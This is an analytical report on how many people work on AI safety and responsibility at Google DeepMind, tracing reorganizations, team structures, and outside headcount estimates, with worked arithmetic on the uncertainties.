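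Google's responsible AI teams stayed outside the new laboratory. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google had put these teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, to stabilize its work on AI ethics. In his note to employees about the merger, Pichai listed responsible AI among the subjects that Google Research would keep under James Manyika. For the next year, these teams would have counted as responsibility staff at Google but not at Google DeepMind.

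The merger's effect on the AGI safety teams is less clear. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) named a vice president of product, a new member of the research leadership and the head of a new scientific board, but no head of safety. Legg, later ASAT's executive sponsor, was one of the five people choosing the board's members. Hassabis expected employees to have "lots of questions" about what the new unit would mean for their teams, so much of the structure was probably still undecided. Some Brain researchers may have moved into AGI safety that year, but no public count separates them from new hires.

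### One organization for safety and alignment

In February 2024 Google DeepMind set up the AI Safety and Alignment organization under Dragan, who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a short news summary, does not include a staff number. According to the summary, Dragan would still spend time at the University of California, Berkeley, where she led an AI safety lab.

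Sumability describes a "new team" for AGI safety that would join an existing group, Scalable Alignment. Much of that team was probably existing staff, because DeepMind already had an Alignment Team alongside Scalable Alignment in 2022, and ASAT grew out of the two. Adding the new team to the 2022 teams would count many of the same people twice.

Dragan's new organization brought together people with different jobs, and its concerns ranged from bad medical advice and the amplification of bias to the safety of AGI. An outsider who switched from counting AGI safety researchers to counting everyone in the organization would have found a larger number, even if nobody had joined the laboratory or changed jobs.

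By August 2024, Dragan led the whole organization and co-led ASAT with Shah, Dafoe and Orr. The organization also included Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment, alongside ASAT.

Within ASAT, the AGI Alignment half had subteams for subjects such as interpretability and oversight, and its members mostly chose their own projects. The Frontier Safety half ran tests for dangerous capabilities, and its leaders more often assigned people to tasks. That difference may have made frontier safety work easier to spread to other teams later, because another team can take over a regular test more easily than a research project that depends on one person's idea.

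### Responsibility teams move in both directions

Google also reorganized its responsibility staff in early 2024. It had created its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. The team checked projects against the company's AI principles and reviewed more than 500 in the year before the change, including Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Jen Gennai, who founded and led the team, left suddenly and that 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, within the global affairs division.

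This was a company-wide team, so moving it changed neither the safety count nor the total staff of Google DeepMind. The Google-wide count also stayed about the same, apart from Gennai and anyone in the remaining 10% who left or stopped doing safety work. Without the team's starting size, the percentage doesn't show how many people moved or how much Trust and Safety grew.

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. In the announcement memo, Pichai wrote that they would be closer to where Google built its models. The transfer raised the laboratory's wider count of safety and responsibility staff, but not ASAT's count or the total across Google. Someone comparing the laboratory's responsibility staff in 2023 and 2024 could easily mistake the transfer for rapid hiring.

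The same memo moved the remaining teams that built AI models from Google Research to Google DeepMind, so the laboratory's total staff rose too. Whether safety and responsibility staff became a larger share depends on how many people came from each side, which Pichai didn't say. Suppose that a laboratory of 2,000 people has 100 safety and responsibility staff, or 5%, and gains another 50. If 500 model builders come with them, the share rises to about 5.9%:

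150 ÷ 2,550 ≈ 0.059

If 1,500 model builders come instead, the share falls to about 4.2%:

150 ÷ 3,550 ≈ 0.042

Even an accurate count of the people who moved wouldn't show how much more work on catastrophic risks the laboratory was doing. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* discussed the memo alongside Google's decision to pause Gemini's image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Pichai wrote about accurate, trustworthy products, standard launch requirements and more testing for vulnerabilities.

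The transfers later changed direction. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move out of DeepMind and into global affairs.

### Leaders and subteams in 2025 and 2026

ASAT had the same four leaders in February 2025 as in August 2024. By December 2025 Dragan, who had started as head of safety, was also one of the leaders of Gemini post-training, where developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of data. Shah headed ASAT and still reported to Dragan.

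Dragan's new role makes it risky to count safety staff by reporting line. Post-training includes making Gemini better at coding or following instructions, so a count of everyone under its leaders would include many people who don't work on safety. Google DeepMind's job advertisements show how closely safety and post-training had come together. In early 2026, it advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* to coordinate all safety initiatives, from the infrastructure for training and testing models to a broad set of AGI safety research projects. The manager would belong to the program management team for post-training and alignment, so a count of ASAT would miss them, although a search for "safety" in job titles would include them.

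Gemini Safety was still separate from ASAT in June 2026. Google DeepMind's job advertisement, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, was for a scientist in Gemini Safety who would work closely with the AGI Safety team and the post-training organization. The scientist would look for ways to train AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, to be "deeply safe and aligned". That sounds a lot like ASAT's work on deep alignment.

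In a July 2026 hiring post, Farquhar and Shah described ASAT as led by Shah and did not mention the other members of the earlier leadership team. Dafoe and Orr may have kept their roles, since a hiring post need not list every manager. Nanda still led the interpretability team. A few weeks later, Kavukcuoglu took over the operations of the whole laboratory, according to *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* (Jungco, 2026).

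ASAT's subteams changed more often than its leaders did. The table leaves out groups that outsiders have listed with ASAT but that belonged to Gemini Safety or included people from outside Google.

| Date | Subteams or areas of work | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Alignment; Scalable Alignment | DeepMind |
| August 2024 | AGI Alignment, including interpretability and scalable oversight; Frontier Safety | ASAT's leaders |
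| Early 2025 | The same two halves, with a small engineering team and a new applied interpretability group | *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*; Google DeepMind |
| About the end of 2025 | Amplified oversight; interpretability; engineering; risk assessment; loss of control | Shallow Review |
| July 2026 | Agent control and monitorability; deep alignment; interpretability; amplified oversight; alignment evaluations; frontier safety; causal alignment | Shah and Farquhar |

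The list grew from two entries to seven, but that is weak evidence of how many people joined. Some of the changes are only in the names. For example, "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" refer to the same kind of work. Shallow Review's "loss of control" group covered both control and alignment evaluations, which Shah and Farquhar list separately. An area of work can also be smaller than a team, or include people from several teams.

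The areas also overlap. ASAT's tests of stealth and situational awareness measure whether a model could act without its monitors noticing and how well it understands its own circumstances. Shah and Farquhar discuss these tests under monitorability, and again under frontier safety because Google's risk assessments use them. Their study of DiffusionGemma, a model that produces text by a different method from most chatbots, belongs to both monitorability and interpretability. Adding up the researchers in each area could therefore count someone who worked on both the tests and the DiffusionGemma study three times.

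### How frontier safety spread across Google

When ASAT's leaders described their team in August 2024, Google had recently published the first Frontier Safety Framework, and ASAT did much of the relevant work itself. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar call frontier safety "a cross-functional effort including many teams across Google".

The policy had applied to the whole company from the beginning. Google puts its most capable models into many products, while a smaller company may have only a chatbot and a service for developers. A small team could write the policy, but it didn't run the products or their security.

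Later versions of the framework brought in more kinds of work. Version 2 added a section on misalignment and made it much clearer which security measures and limits on a model's use Google would expect at various levels of dangerous capability. Preventing model theft is a job for security engineers, whom a count of alignment researchers would leave out. Version 3 added harmful manipulation, in which a model might change people's beliefs or behavior in damaging ways. Version 3.1 added levels for less severe risks, with lighter obligations.

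Partner teams also took on some of the testing and wrote papers on how to test for harmful manipulation and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Google's risk report on Gemini 3 Pro used research from these teams as well as from ASAT. ASAT also contributes to protective measures, but Shah and Farquhar say it does so "less centrally".

A protective measure can involve many people. For example, deploying the probes that detect misuse of Gemini was complicated because it affected many parts of the system that runs Gemini. An engineer who changed one of those parts helped make the model safer, perhaps for a few weeks, before returning to other work, and probably never had "safety" in their job title.

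A simple example shows what this does to a count. One company has 20 specialists in a frontier safety team, all working on it full-time. Another has no such team, but 100 people in ten product and security teams each give it a tenth of their time:

100 × 1/10 = 10

The second company has five times as many people working on frontier safety as the first, but they spend half as much time on it in total. The table adds a third company, which has both the specialists and the part-time contributors.

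| Arrangement | Named team | Headcount | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 specialists in one team | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 people in ten teams, a tenth of their time each | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 120 | 30 |

Google is most like the third company, since ASAT still works on frontier safety alongside the other teams. If a company went from the first arrangement to the third, its named team would stay at 20 while the working time rose by half. An outsider who counted only the team would see no growth, while one who counted everyone involved would report a sixfold increase in safety staff, which is even further from the change in working time.

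The opposite can happen as well. Suppose that the third company hires five more specialists the next year, but the other 100 people are busy with a product launch and cut their safety work from a tenth of their time to a fiftieth. The specialist team grows from 20 to 25, yet the total working time falls from 30 to 27:

25 + (100 × 1/50) = 27

Working time isn't a perfect measure either. Ten specialists may be better at designing a difficult test than 100 engineers who each spend half a day a week on it, but the engineers may get more done in the same number of hours if the task is to change ten products they already know.

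### Safety in production or nobody in charge

The spread of frontier safety could mean that safety has become a normal part of building Gemini. One reason to want this, Shah told Wiblin, is that developers have to produce a single version of the model that meets perhaps 100 requirements, such as answering quickly and working in several languages. A change meant to make the model safer can unexpectedly harm something else, so a specialist team working alone could spend a year on a method that the people who build Gemini can't use.

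ASAT's recent work with the Gemini teams on deep alignment is consistent with that argument. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, a Google DeepMind job advertisement from July 2026, lists working with the rest of Google to apply ASAT's techniques and advising executives on safety as parts of ASAT's role. Shah and Farquhar also credit the Frontier Safety Framework with keeping Google aware of severe risks and starting work on protections long before they were needed. They have an interest in that conclusion because their team helped create the framework, but this approach has produced the probes and the monitors on Google's internal agents, which are already in use.

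Spreading the work could also mean that nobody in particular is responsible for it. In the example above, each of the ten teams does as much frontier safety work as one full-time employee would, but nobody on those teams does it full time. If a manager shifts that time to other work before a deadline, nobody resigns or transfers, so even a careful staff count would miss the loss.

Employees raised a similar worry when most of the Responsible Innovation team moved to Trust and Safety in 2024. Digital Watch reported that it was unclear how AI principles reviews would continue, and that Google said the work would go on but gave no details. But most teams at Google had never been required to consult the reviewers, so having a clear name and a known leader didn't guarantee that the rest of the company would listen to the team.

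Pichai claimed that the April 2024 reorganization would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". That is plausible when a whole team moves, because its members can keep their duties while their manager reports to someone else, but less convincing for frontier safety, where many people took on small pieces of the work on top of their main jobs.

Some responsibility is still easy to trace. Shah said in December 2025 that if he saw a serious problem with a model, he would take it to Dragan, and if she agreed, she could recommend against the launch to people higher up. ASAT's role is advisory, so Pichai could overrule both of them. Dragan's position in post-training gives such a warning more weight with the people who build Gemini, but it also means that she judges the warning while sharing responsibility for getting the model finished.

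This procedure covers the decision to launch a model better than the daily work that follows. If one of ten teams neglects its part of a monitor, Shah and Dragan may never hear about the problem. Google could reduce that risk by naming a person responsible for each safeguard and recording how much time each team spends on it. Publishing the totals would also give outsiders a better measure of frontier safety work than the size of ASAT.

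## The responsibility unit of about 90 people and the 2026 reorganization

Google DeepMind's Responsibility unit had about 90 people in August 2026, nearly twice the top of the 30-to-50 range that Shah had given for ASAT two years earlier. The number became public because Google was about to move the unit to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Drecksler (2026) writes in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, and Blueprint for Free Speech adds that the newspaper had also seen discussions on internal message boards.

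Google planned the move for early September, according to DIGITIMES. All three accounts predate September, so they are evidence that Google had decided to move the unit, but not that the move took place.

### What the unit does

Helen King leads the unit, whose staff test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and study chatbots' psychological effects on users. Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent is most useful before the model launches, when a bad result can still delay the release. Much of the research on whether people become dependent on a chatbot can only happen after launch, because it may take months and need real users.

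The weapons testing is clearly frontier safety work, and a count of ASAT alone would miss it. The psychological studies are harder to classify. They could be considered consumer protection and left out of a count of AGI safety staff, but the Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation, where a researcher who knows how chatbots change people's beliefs would be useful.

The breakdown of the 90 people across these jobs isn't public, and it greatly affects any count of frontier safety staff. If a third of them tested models for weapons risks, the unit would add 30 people to the count, as many as all of ASAT at the low end of Shah's range. If only five did, the count would hardly change.

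Separating researchers from policy staff would be difficult even with a list of job titles. For example, Google DeepMind advertised for an *Emerging Impacts Manager*, who would use technical knowledge of AI models to assess their safety and their effects on the world, then advise others in the laboratory, including the Responsibility and Safety Council. Whether or not this job belongs to King's unit, it is partly research and partly policy, and two careful people could easily classify it differently.

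### The changes that began on August 5

The unit's move was part of a broader effort to integrate the lab with the rest of Google. On August 5, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Neither Pichai's nor Hassabis's message to staff about the new roles mentioned the Responsibility unit.

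Google didn't appoint a new chief executive for the laboratory. Three of its engineers saw this as a loss of independence, Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One called it a "small step" in a trend already under way, and another said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

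On August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at a laboratory-wide meeting that daily work would stay the same, but that several nontechnical teams were moving from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate reporting structure. Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* attributes the news about the teams to two people with knowledge of the meeting. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about the laboratory's structure.

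Cai doesn't name the teams. The Responsibility unit could have been one of them, since news of its move came only about three weeks later. But "nontechnical" is an odd description of a unit that tests models for weapons risks and had advertised for a research engineer the year before. Either the leaders used the word loosely or Google decided on the unit's move separately. If Google classes the unit as nontechnical in its records, a company figure for "technical safety staff" would have left out the unit's engineers even while they worked in the laboratory.

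Hassabis's new job is close to some of the unit's work. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would explore research and strategy on the effects of AGI on society. Google DeepMind would therefore have a chair who works on those effects, while the unit that studies how chatbots affect people belonged to another division. The spokesperson also said Hassabis would have few direct reports, though his staff could still be large if each of them managed many people.

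The new structure also changes who settles disagreements. Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions for Google DeepMind, according to a Google spokesperson. Suppose King's staff find a worrying result in a new model, but the Gemini team considers it too minor to delay the launch. While both groups belong to the laboratory, its head can decide between them. Once the unit is in global affairs, Pichai is the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both. A serious warning might then reach the top of the company faster, but staff may hesitate to take a moderate one to the chief executive.

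King also co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes as a "longstanding internal review group". If King moved to global affairs with the unit and kept that role, a count of the laboratory's own employees would leave King out, even though King would still help to run its internal project reviews.

### Independence and access to the Gemini teams

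Members of the unit told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. They also worried they would get worse at detecting threats, including cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES. Some asked to join research groups staying in Google DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

The concern is that testers with less access to a model's developers may miss new risks. Suppose that, a month before a launch, developers give a model the ability to search chemistry databases and run calculations. A tester who eats lunch with them may hear about it and write new questions that require those tools. A tester in another division might receive the finished model a week before the launch, run the old questions competently and accurately report that the results haven't changed, but miss the new risk. Blueprint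 for Free Speech raises the same concern more generally, saying that with less access to Gemini's developers, the staff might not know which research questions to ask.

Google had made a similar argument itself in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams into the laboratory.

In 2026 Google argued for putting responsibility teams closer to one another. It told the Wall Street Journal that this would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products", and denied that the change would harm its safety programs. The argument has some force, because Google's Trust and Safety team already belongs to global affairs and deals with products that DeepMind doesn't run. A researcher who found that a chatbot reinforced some users' delusions could more easily tell the people who write the rules for those products. The unit might then have more influence on Google as a whole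 but less on the training of Gemini.

Loss of independence is a less straightforward objection, because the unit wasn't fully independent before. In the laboratory, it belonged to an organization under pressure to release Gemini models, and a tester who delayed a launch would have delayed colleagues' work. Moving testers away from the people whose product they test is a common way to protect their judgment. Global affairs has a different conflict of interest, because it lobbies on laws about chatbots. Its managers might not want anyone to publish a study showing that chatbots make some teenagers lonelier. The move may therefore be better for the independence of the weapons tests than for that of the psychological studies, provided that the testers can still see the models early enough.

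Google has run responsibility work from global affairs before. Its Responsible Innovation team was in that division's compliance and integrity office, according to OODA Loop. The team reviewed hundreds of projects a year, so people outside the laboratory can still see a lot of what a company does. But reviewers can often work from documents and interviews, while testers need the model itself, computing power to run it, and time before the launch.

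Google's assurance about King's unit is as hard for outsiders to check as the one it gave when it restructured that earlier team in 2024.

Both sides had reasons to argue as they did. The unit's members knew their work best, but they were about to lose their place in a famous research laboratory, which they might have resented even if their work was unaffected. Google was losing well-known researchers that summer and wouldn't have wanted to seem to be downgrading safety. The transfer requests are better evidence of alarm than the complaints, because asking to leave a team is a more serious step than posting on a message board. But the published accounts say only that "some" people asked, which could mean three or 30.

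Anyone allowed to switch groups would still count as laboratory staff, and perhaps as safety staff, depending on the new group. Because Google refused at least some requests to switch, the number leaving the laboratory should be closer to the unit's full size, unless people resigned instead.

### Adding the unit to the figures for ASAT

The unit's 90 people and Shah's range of 30 to 50 together give:

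90 + 30 = 120, and 90 + 50 = 140

The table shows what happens to this total if the move went ahead as planned and nobody left.

| Who is counted | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| ASAT only | 30 to 50 | 30 to 50 |
| ASAT and the Responsibility unit, if they work in Google DeepMind | 120 to 140 | 30 to 50 |
| ASAT and the Responsibility unit, anywhere in Google | 120 to 140 | 120 to 140 |

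Someone who compared the laboratory before and after the move, without knowing about it, would conclude that the laboratory had cut these staff by 64% to 75%. ASAT would have to gain 90 people to make up for the loss in the laboratory's total. That is about as many as the whole team would have had in July 2026 if it had grown from 50 at 38% a year.

The total of 120 to 140 also mixes dates, because ASAT's figure is from August 2024 and the Responsibility unit's is from August 2026. Under the growth rates considered earlier, from none to 38% a year, ASAT could have 30 to 92 people in 2026, which would make the total 120 to 182. Most of the uncertainty comes from ASAT, even though it is probably the smaller group. If "about 90" means anything from 85 to 94, rounding changes the original total only slightly, to between 115 and 144.

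Some people might be counted in both figures. The overlap is probably small, because Shah's range left out at least some staff who worked on present-day safety and the Responsibility unit has its own managers. But someone could have moved from one group to the other in the two years between the figures and been counted in both. If ten people had done so, the number of different people would be 110 to 130.

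A larger problem is that the sum leaves out Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment, the two other teams in the AI Safety and Alignment organization in 2024. It therefore covers more than ASAT but not all the laboratory's safety and responsibility staff, and matches none of the four boundaries. As an estimate of all those staff before the move, 120 to 140 is more likely to be too low than too high. Gemini Safety trains and tests every new generation of Gemini models, so it is unlikely to have only a few people.

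The move also affects comparisons with other companies. A company that keeps the people who test its models for weapons risks and those who study chatbot users in the same organization as its model developers would appear to have more safety staff than Google DeepMind, even if Google employed just as many people for the same jobs. A fair comparison would have to add King's unit back to Google DeepMind's total or leave the equivalent teams out of the other company's.

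### How reliable the figure is

The figure of 90 is more precise than Shah's range because it came out when Google was reorganizing the unit. To move a unit, a company has to decide whose manager will change, so someone at Google must have had a list of names. Shah was answering a reader's question about how many people did a certain kind of work, and there is no official list of those people.

The figure is publicly known from a single Wall Street Journal report. Drecksler and Blueprint for Free Speech both credit the Journal, and DIGITIMES gave the same number a day after Drecksler, so their agreement doesn't show that each checked it independently. Blueprint for Free Speech gives 90, while the other two say "roughly 90", which is safer.

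An internal email is good evidence that Google intended to move the unit and fairly good evidence of the unit's size, but it isn't a staff list. The published accounts don't specify whether the 90 include interns, contractors, vacant jobs, or the assistants and program managers who support the researchers. They also don't specify how much of each person's time went to the unit's work. If 20 of the 90 spent half their week on other projects, the unit would have 80 full-time equivalents.

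No earlier figure for the unit is public, so it is also unclear whether the unit has grown or shrunk since 2024. Google moved Responsible AI teams into the laboratory that year, and some of those people may be among the 90.

A labor dispute could eventually lead to a different kind of staff count. In May 2026 a group of Google DeepMind employees in London began a campaign for a union. Google declined to recognize it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides have clashed over which staff the union would represent, a person familiar with the talks told Nolan. Any agreement would have to define that group in writing, and the definition could include or exclude members of King's unit who work in London. The resulting count would cover much more than safety staff, but Google and its employees would have agreed on whom to include.

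## Counts made by outsiders from papers, directories and surveys

The Future of Life Institute has asked Google DeepMind how many people are on its safety teams. In its survey for the AI Safety Index, the Institute asks companies to list every team that focuses mainly on technical AI safety research, and to give each team's name, purpose and approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. It asks them to count each person once, under that person's main team.

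An answer to the institute would have been more useful than any figure now public. The institute's definition of technical safety research includes interpretability, oversight, control and tests for dangerous capabilities, so it covers ASAT and perhaps the people in the Responsibility unit who test models for weapons risks. The institute also asks companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from research on fundamental problems, which would have helped separate Gemini Safety from ASAT. The total would exclude product engineers who spend a tenth of their time on safety, because their main team does other work.

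### The question Google DeepMind left blank

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), Google DeepMind didn't return the survey for the July 2025 edition. It took part in the next two editions but appears to have left the question about safety teams blank both times. In the answers published in December 2025, it seems to have skipped that whole part of the survey. In July 2026 it answered the questions just before and after the one about teams, which makes the omission look more deliberate. But the published table also puts Google DeepMind's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenAI's column, so the editors could also have lost its answer about teams.

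Leaving out the number was normal. The institute had told companies that it would publish their answers and that they could skip anything difficult or inconvenient. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving staff numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave any. In December it listed its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, with 20 to 30 people in total. In July it listed only a "Safety Center", with "10+". The July figure may be lower because Z.ai listed fewer teams, rather than because it had lost safety staff.

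### An estimate from team pages and profiles

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. His tally of the whole field lists about 70 technical organizations with roughly 600 full-time equivalents in total. A separate list of non-technical organizations includes another 10 at Google DeepMind for governance.

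For each organization, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and what the organization had produced and who was involved, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Nanda's, and warned that a company might have many other employees who work on safety some of the time. His boundary is therefore close to ASAT's, though he estimated working time and Shah counted people.

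Thirty is also the bottom of Shah's range from a year earlier. McAleese didn't mention that range when he explained his method, so he probably wasn't repeating it. He said he had used research agendas, and gave Google DeepMind's as an example. He may have meant *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which has 30 authors. If so, his estimate may be little more than a count of the names on that paper.

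Some readers thought the number was too low. One was surprised that McAleese had found so few technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had "40+ people now", but didn't give a reason. McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating the number at both companies because they had grown quickly.

McAleese's figure for Anthropic gives the critics some support. He put its technical safety staff at 40, but Nanda said the same month that Anthropic's interpretability team alone had 25 or more people. That would leave about 15 for all of Anthropic's other safety research, including its alignment science, safeguards and red-teaming groups. If McAleese missed people there, he could easily have missed some at Google DeepMind.

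A third reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years since his 2022 tally, and suggested that he was still undercounting the field by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the increases to organizations he had added and to a change in how he modeled earlier years. Neither is a reason to think he missed people at Google DeepMind, which was already on his list. If the correction did apply to Google DeepMind, it would give 45 to 60.

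The tally can't measure ASAT's growth because McAleese gave each organization its 2025 size for every year since its founding. His graph therefore includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, six years before it had an AGI safety team. He acknowledged that this was probably too high. The graph shows the field's technical staff growing by 21% a year, but that growth comes from new organizations, so the rate doesn't apply to ASAT.

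### Counting authors

The number of papers the team publishes is a poor guide to its size. The Future of Life Institute, extending a list that Zach Stein-Perlman began, counted 40 Google DeepMind publications relevant to extreme risks from January 2023 to May 2026: 13 in 2023, 11 in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 7 in the first five months of 2026. Annual output fell by about 30% between 2023 and 2025, although ASAT nearly doubled in size during the first 20 months of that period.

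The names on the papers are more informative. The April 2025 plan has 30 authors, 23 of them listed as "core contributors". The 23 don't include the first author, Shah, or senior figures such as Legg and Dragan. Shallow Review gives no headcount for Google DeepMind but lists 14 of its safety papers and posts with their authors, including the April 2025 plan. Those author lists contain 99 names but only 47 different people, because many appear more than once. Five people appear under two versions of their name, such as "bilalchughtai" and "Bilal Chughtai", so counting each version separately would give 52.

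Some of the 47 should not be in a count of ASAT. Vladimir Mikulik had left Google DeepMind by the time the April 2025 plan was published. Legg was ASAT's executive sponsor rather than one of its researchers. Four Flynn, Raluca Ada Popa and Mikel Rodriguez wrote about evaluating cyberattack threats, work that Shah and Farquhar credit to a partner team. Turner, Chughtai and Engels belonged to ASAT in 2025 but left in 2026.

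| People counted | April 2025 plan | All 14 publications |
|---|---|---|
| Different authors | 30 | 47 |
| Without Mikulik | 29 | 46 |
| Also without Legg, Flynn, Popa and Rodriguez | 26 | 42 |
| Also without Turner, Chughtai and Engels | 25 | 39 |

The third row is the best to compare with other figures for 2025. The last row excludes people who have left but doesn't add anyone who has joined, so it isn't an estimate for late 2026.

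### How many people the author lists miss

A single paper's author list can leave out much of a team. The two posts about the interpretability team's strategy have the same eight authors, including Nanda, which matches Wiblin's figure of eight for the team. Only three of them, Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, are also listed as authors on the April 2025 plan. The following month the laboratory published a paper on tests of stealth and situational awareness, and four of its nine authors weren't listed on the plan either.

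The overlap between author lists gives a rough idea of how many people are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark some fish, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. After the removals in the third row, the April 2025 plan has 26 authors and the other 13 publications have 30. Fourteen people are in both groups. If the plan included the same proportion of all the laboratory's safety authors as it did of those 30, the total would be:

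26 × 30 ÷ 14 ≈ 56

The estimate assumes that everyone is equally likely to appear on a paper, which isn't true. Shah appears on eight of the 14 publications, and such frequent authors increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Anyone who joined after April 2025 couldn't have been an author of the plan, which makes the estimate too high. It also leaves out employees who never publish. It is best taken as a sign that the laboratory has more than 42 safety authors.

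Adding older papers would raise the total but might not make it more accurate. The reference list of *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives 27 authors for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2024. Judging by surnames and initials, only seven of them are also listed as authors on the April 2025 plan. Adding the 2024 paper to the 14 publications would raise the number of different authors from 47 to 64.

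Many of those additional authors were probably never in ASAT. Calculating backward from Shah's range gives a team of about 22 to 36 people at the end of 2023. If all 27 authors had been members, they would have made up at least three-quarters of the team, leaving few people for interpretability, oversight and other work. Some probably came from other teams to build or run particular tests. Others may have belonged to ASAT and left before the 2025 plan. If so, a count that combines the papers includes both them and their replacements.

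### Who publishes and who doesn't

Outside counts most easily miss people whose work stays inside Google. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the amplified oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments it had not yet published, and that most of ASAT's work on protective measures was unpublished.

Evaluators can be similarly hard to find, because someone who tests each new Gemini model before release may mostly write internal reports or contribute to a document that Google publishes under its own name. Counting everyone on the long author lists of Google's Gemini reports would inflate the total, because most of those people do no safety work.

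Counting everyone named on ASAT's papers as Google DeepMind staff would give too high a number, because some are outside collaborators. ASAT helped write a position paper with various other organizations on why developers should preserve readable reasoning in AI models. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on monitoring AI systems, and with the research group Epoch AI on comparing benchmarks.

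Counting only people who list Google DeepMind as their affiliation on a paper removes some of these people but not all. An intern who spent three months at Google can correctly list Google DeepMind as an affiliation and be back at university when the paper appears. A partner-team engineer who contributed one test has the same affiliation as a full-time member of ASAT. The April 2025 plan has a note about Mikulik's departure, but papers don't get a new note each time an author changes jobs.

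McAleese's use of LinkedIn and team pages can find some people who don't publish. But profiles can be out of date, and an engineer at Google DeepMind may not list a team. These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has compared McAleese's figure of 30 with a staff list.

### Comparison with the leaders' range

The table puts the results for Google DeepMind side by side.

| Date | Who or what was counted | Result |
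|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Authors of the technical safety plan, after removals | 26 people |
| 2025 | Authors of 14 safety publications, after removals | 42 people |
| 2025 | Safety authors, estimated from the overlap between publications | About 56 people |
| September 2025 | Technical safety staff, estimated by McAleese | 30 full-time equivalents |
| September 2025 | Governance staff, estimated by McAleese | 10 full-time equivalents |
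| After September 2025 | Google DeepMind's "safety team", according to a reader | 40 or more people |
| December 2025 and July 2026 | Technical safety staff, requested by the Future of Life Institute | No answer found |

Shah's range of 30 to 50 contains McAleese's estimate of 30, the reader's 40 and the 42 authors. The April 2025 plan has 26 authors, slightly below the range, but not everyone in ASAT helped write it. The estimate of 56 is slightly above the range, but some of the people it includes may belong to Gemini Safety or partner teams.

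The estimates seem to agree a little less closely after allowing for their dates. If the team grew by 20% a year after Shah gave the range, it would have had 37 to 61 people by September 2025, so the counts of 42 and 56 would fit and McAleese's 30 would be too low. If it didn't grow, 30 would still be possible. Part-time members could also explain some of the gap.

Adding McAleese's 10 governance staff gives 40, the middle of Shah's range, but Shah didn't say whether the range included anyone from Dafoe's governance team, so the match means little. McAleese's 10 also can't include most of the Responsibility unit, which had about 90 people in August 2026, unless the unit grew enormously after that count.

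All the outside estimates of safety researchers therefore cover roughly the same group as Shah's, people who do technical research on severe risks. They should be far smaller than the 120 to 140 for ASAT and the Responsibility unit combined. None of the outsiders has tried to count Gemini Safety separately, and author lists would be a poor way to do it because much of that team's work goes into training Gemini.

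## The safety teams compared with the staff of Google's AI organizations

Google has never published a staff total for Google DeepMind, so calculating the share of its staff who work on safety requires an estimate of the total. Public estimates since 2024 range from about 4,000 to 7,000 people. The safety headcount can also be compared with the staff of DeepMind's British company, the staff of Google Research, the people who build Gemini, or everyone at Alphabet.

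### How many people work at Google DeepMind

In August 2024, TIME reported that nearly 200 of the laboratory's workers had signed a letter, dated May 16, that called on Google to drop its contracts with military organizations. The signatures represented "some 5%" of the laboratory's headcount. TIME didn't print the headcount itself, but the two figures imply it:

200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000

Both figures are approximate. If "nearly 200" means 190 to 199 and "some 5%" means 4.5% to 5.5%, the laboratory had about 3,500 to 4,400 people.

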